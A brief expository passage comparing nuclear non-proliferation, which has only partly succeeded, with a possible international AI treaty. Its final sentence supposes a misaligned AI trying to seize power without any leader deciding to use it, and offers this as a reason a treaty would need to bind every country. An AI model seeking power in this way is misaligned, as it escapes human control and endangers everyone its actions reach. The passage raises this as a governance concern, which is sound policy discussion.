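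Nuclear non-proliferation has also only partly succeeded. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the main treaty, and North Korea left it before testing a bomb. The world has survived this because a country can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them, and its leaders know that others would retaliate. A misaligned AI might try to seize power without any leader deciding to use it, so an AI treaty might have to stop even a country like North Korea from building one.
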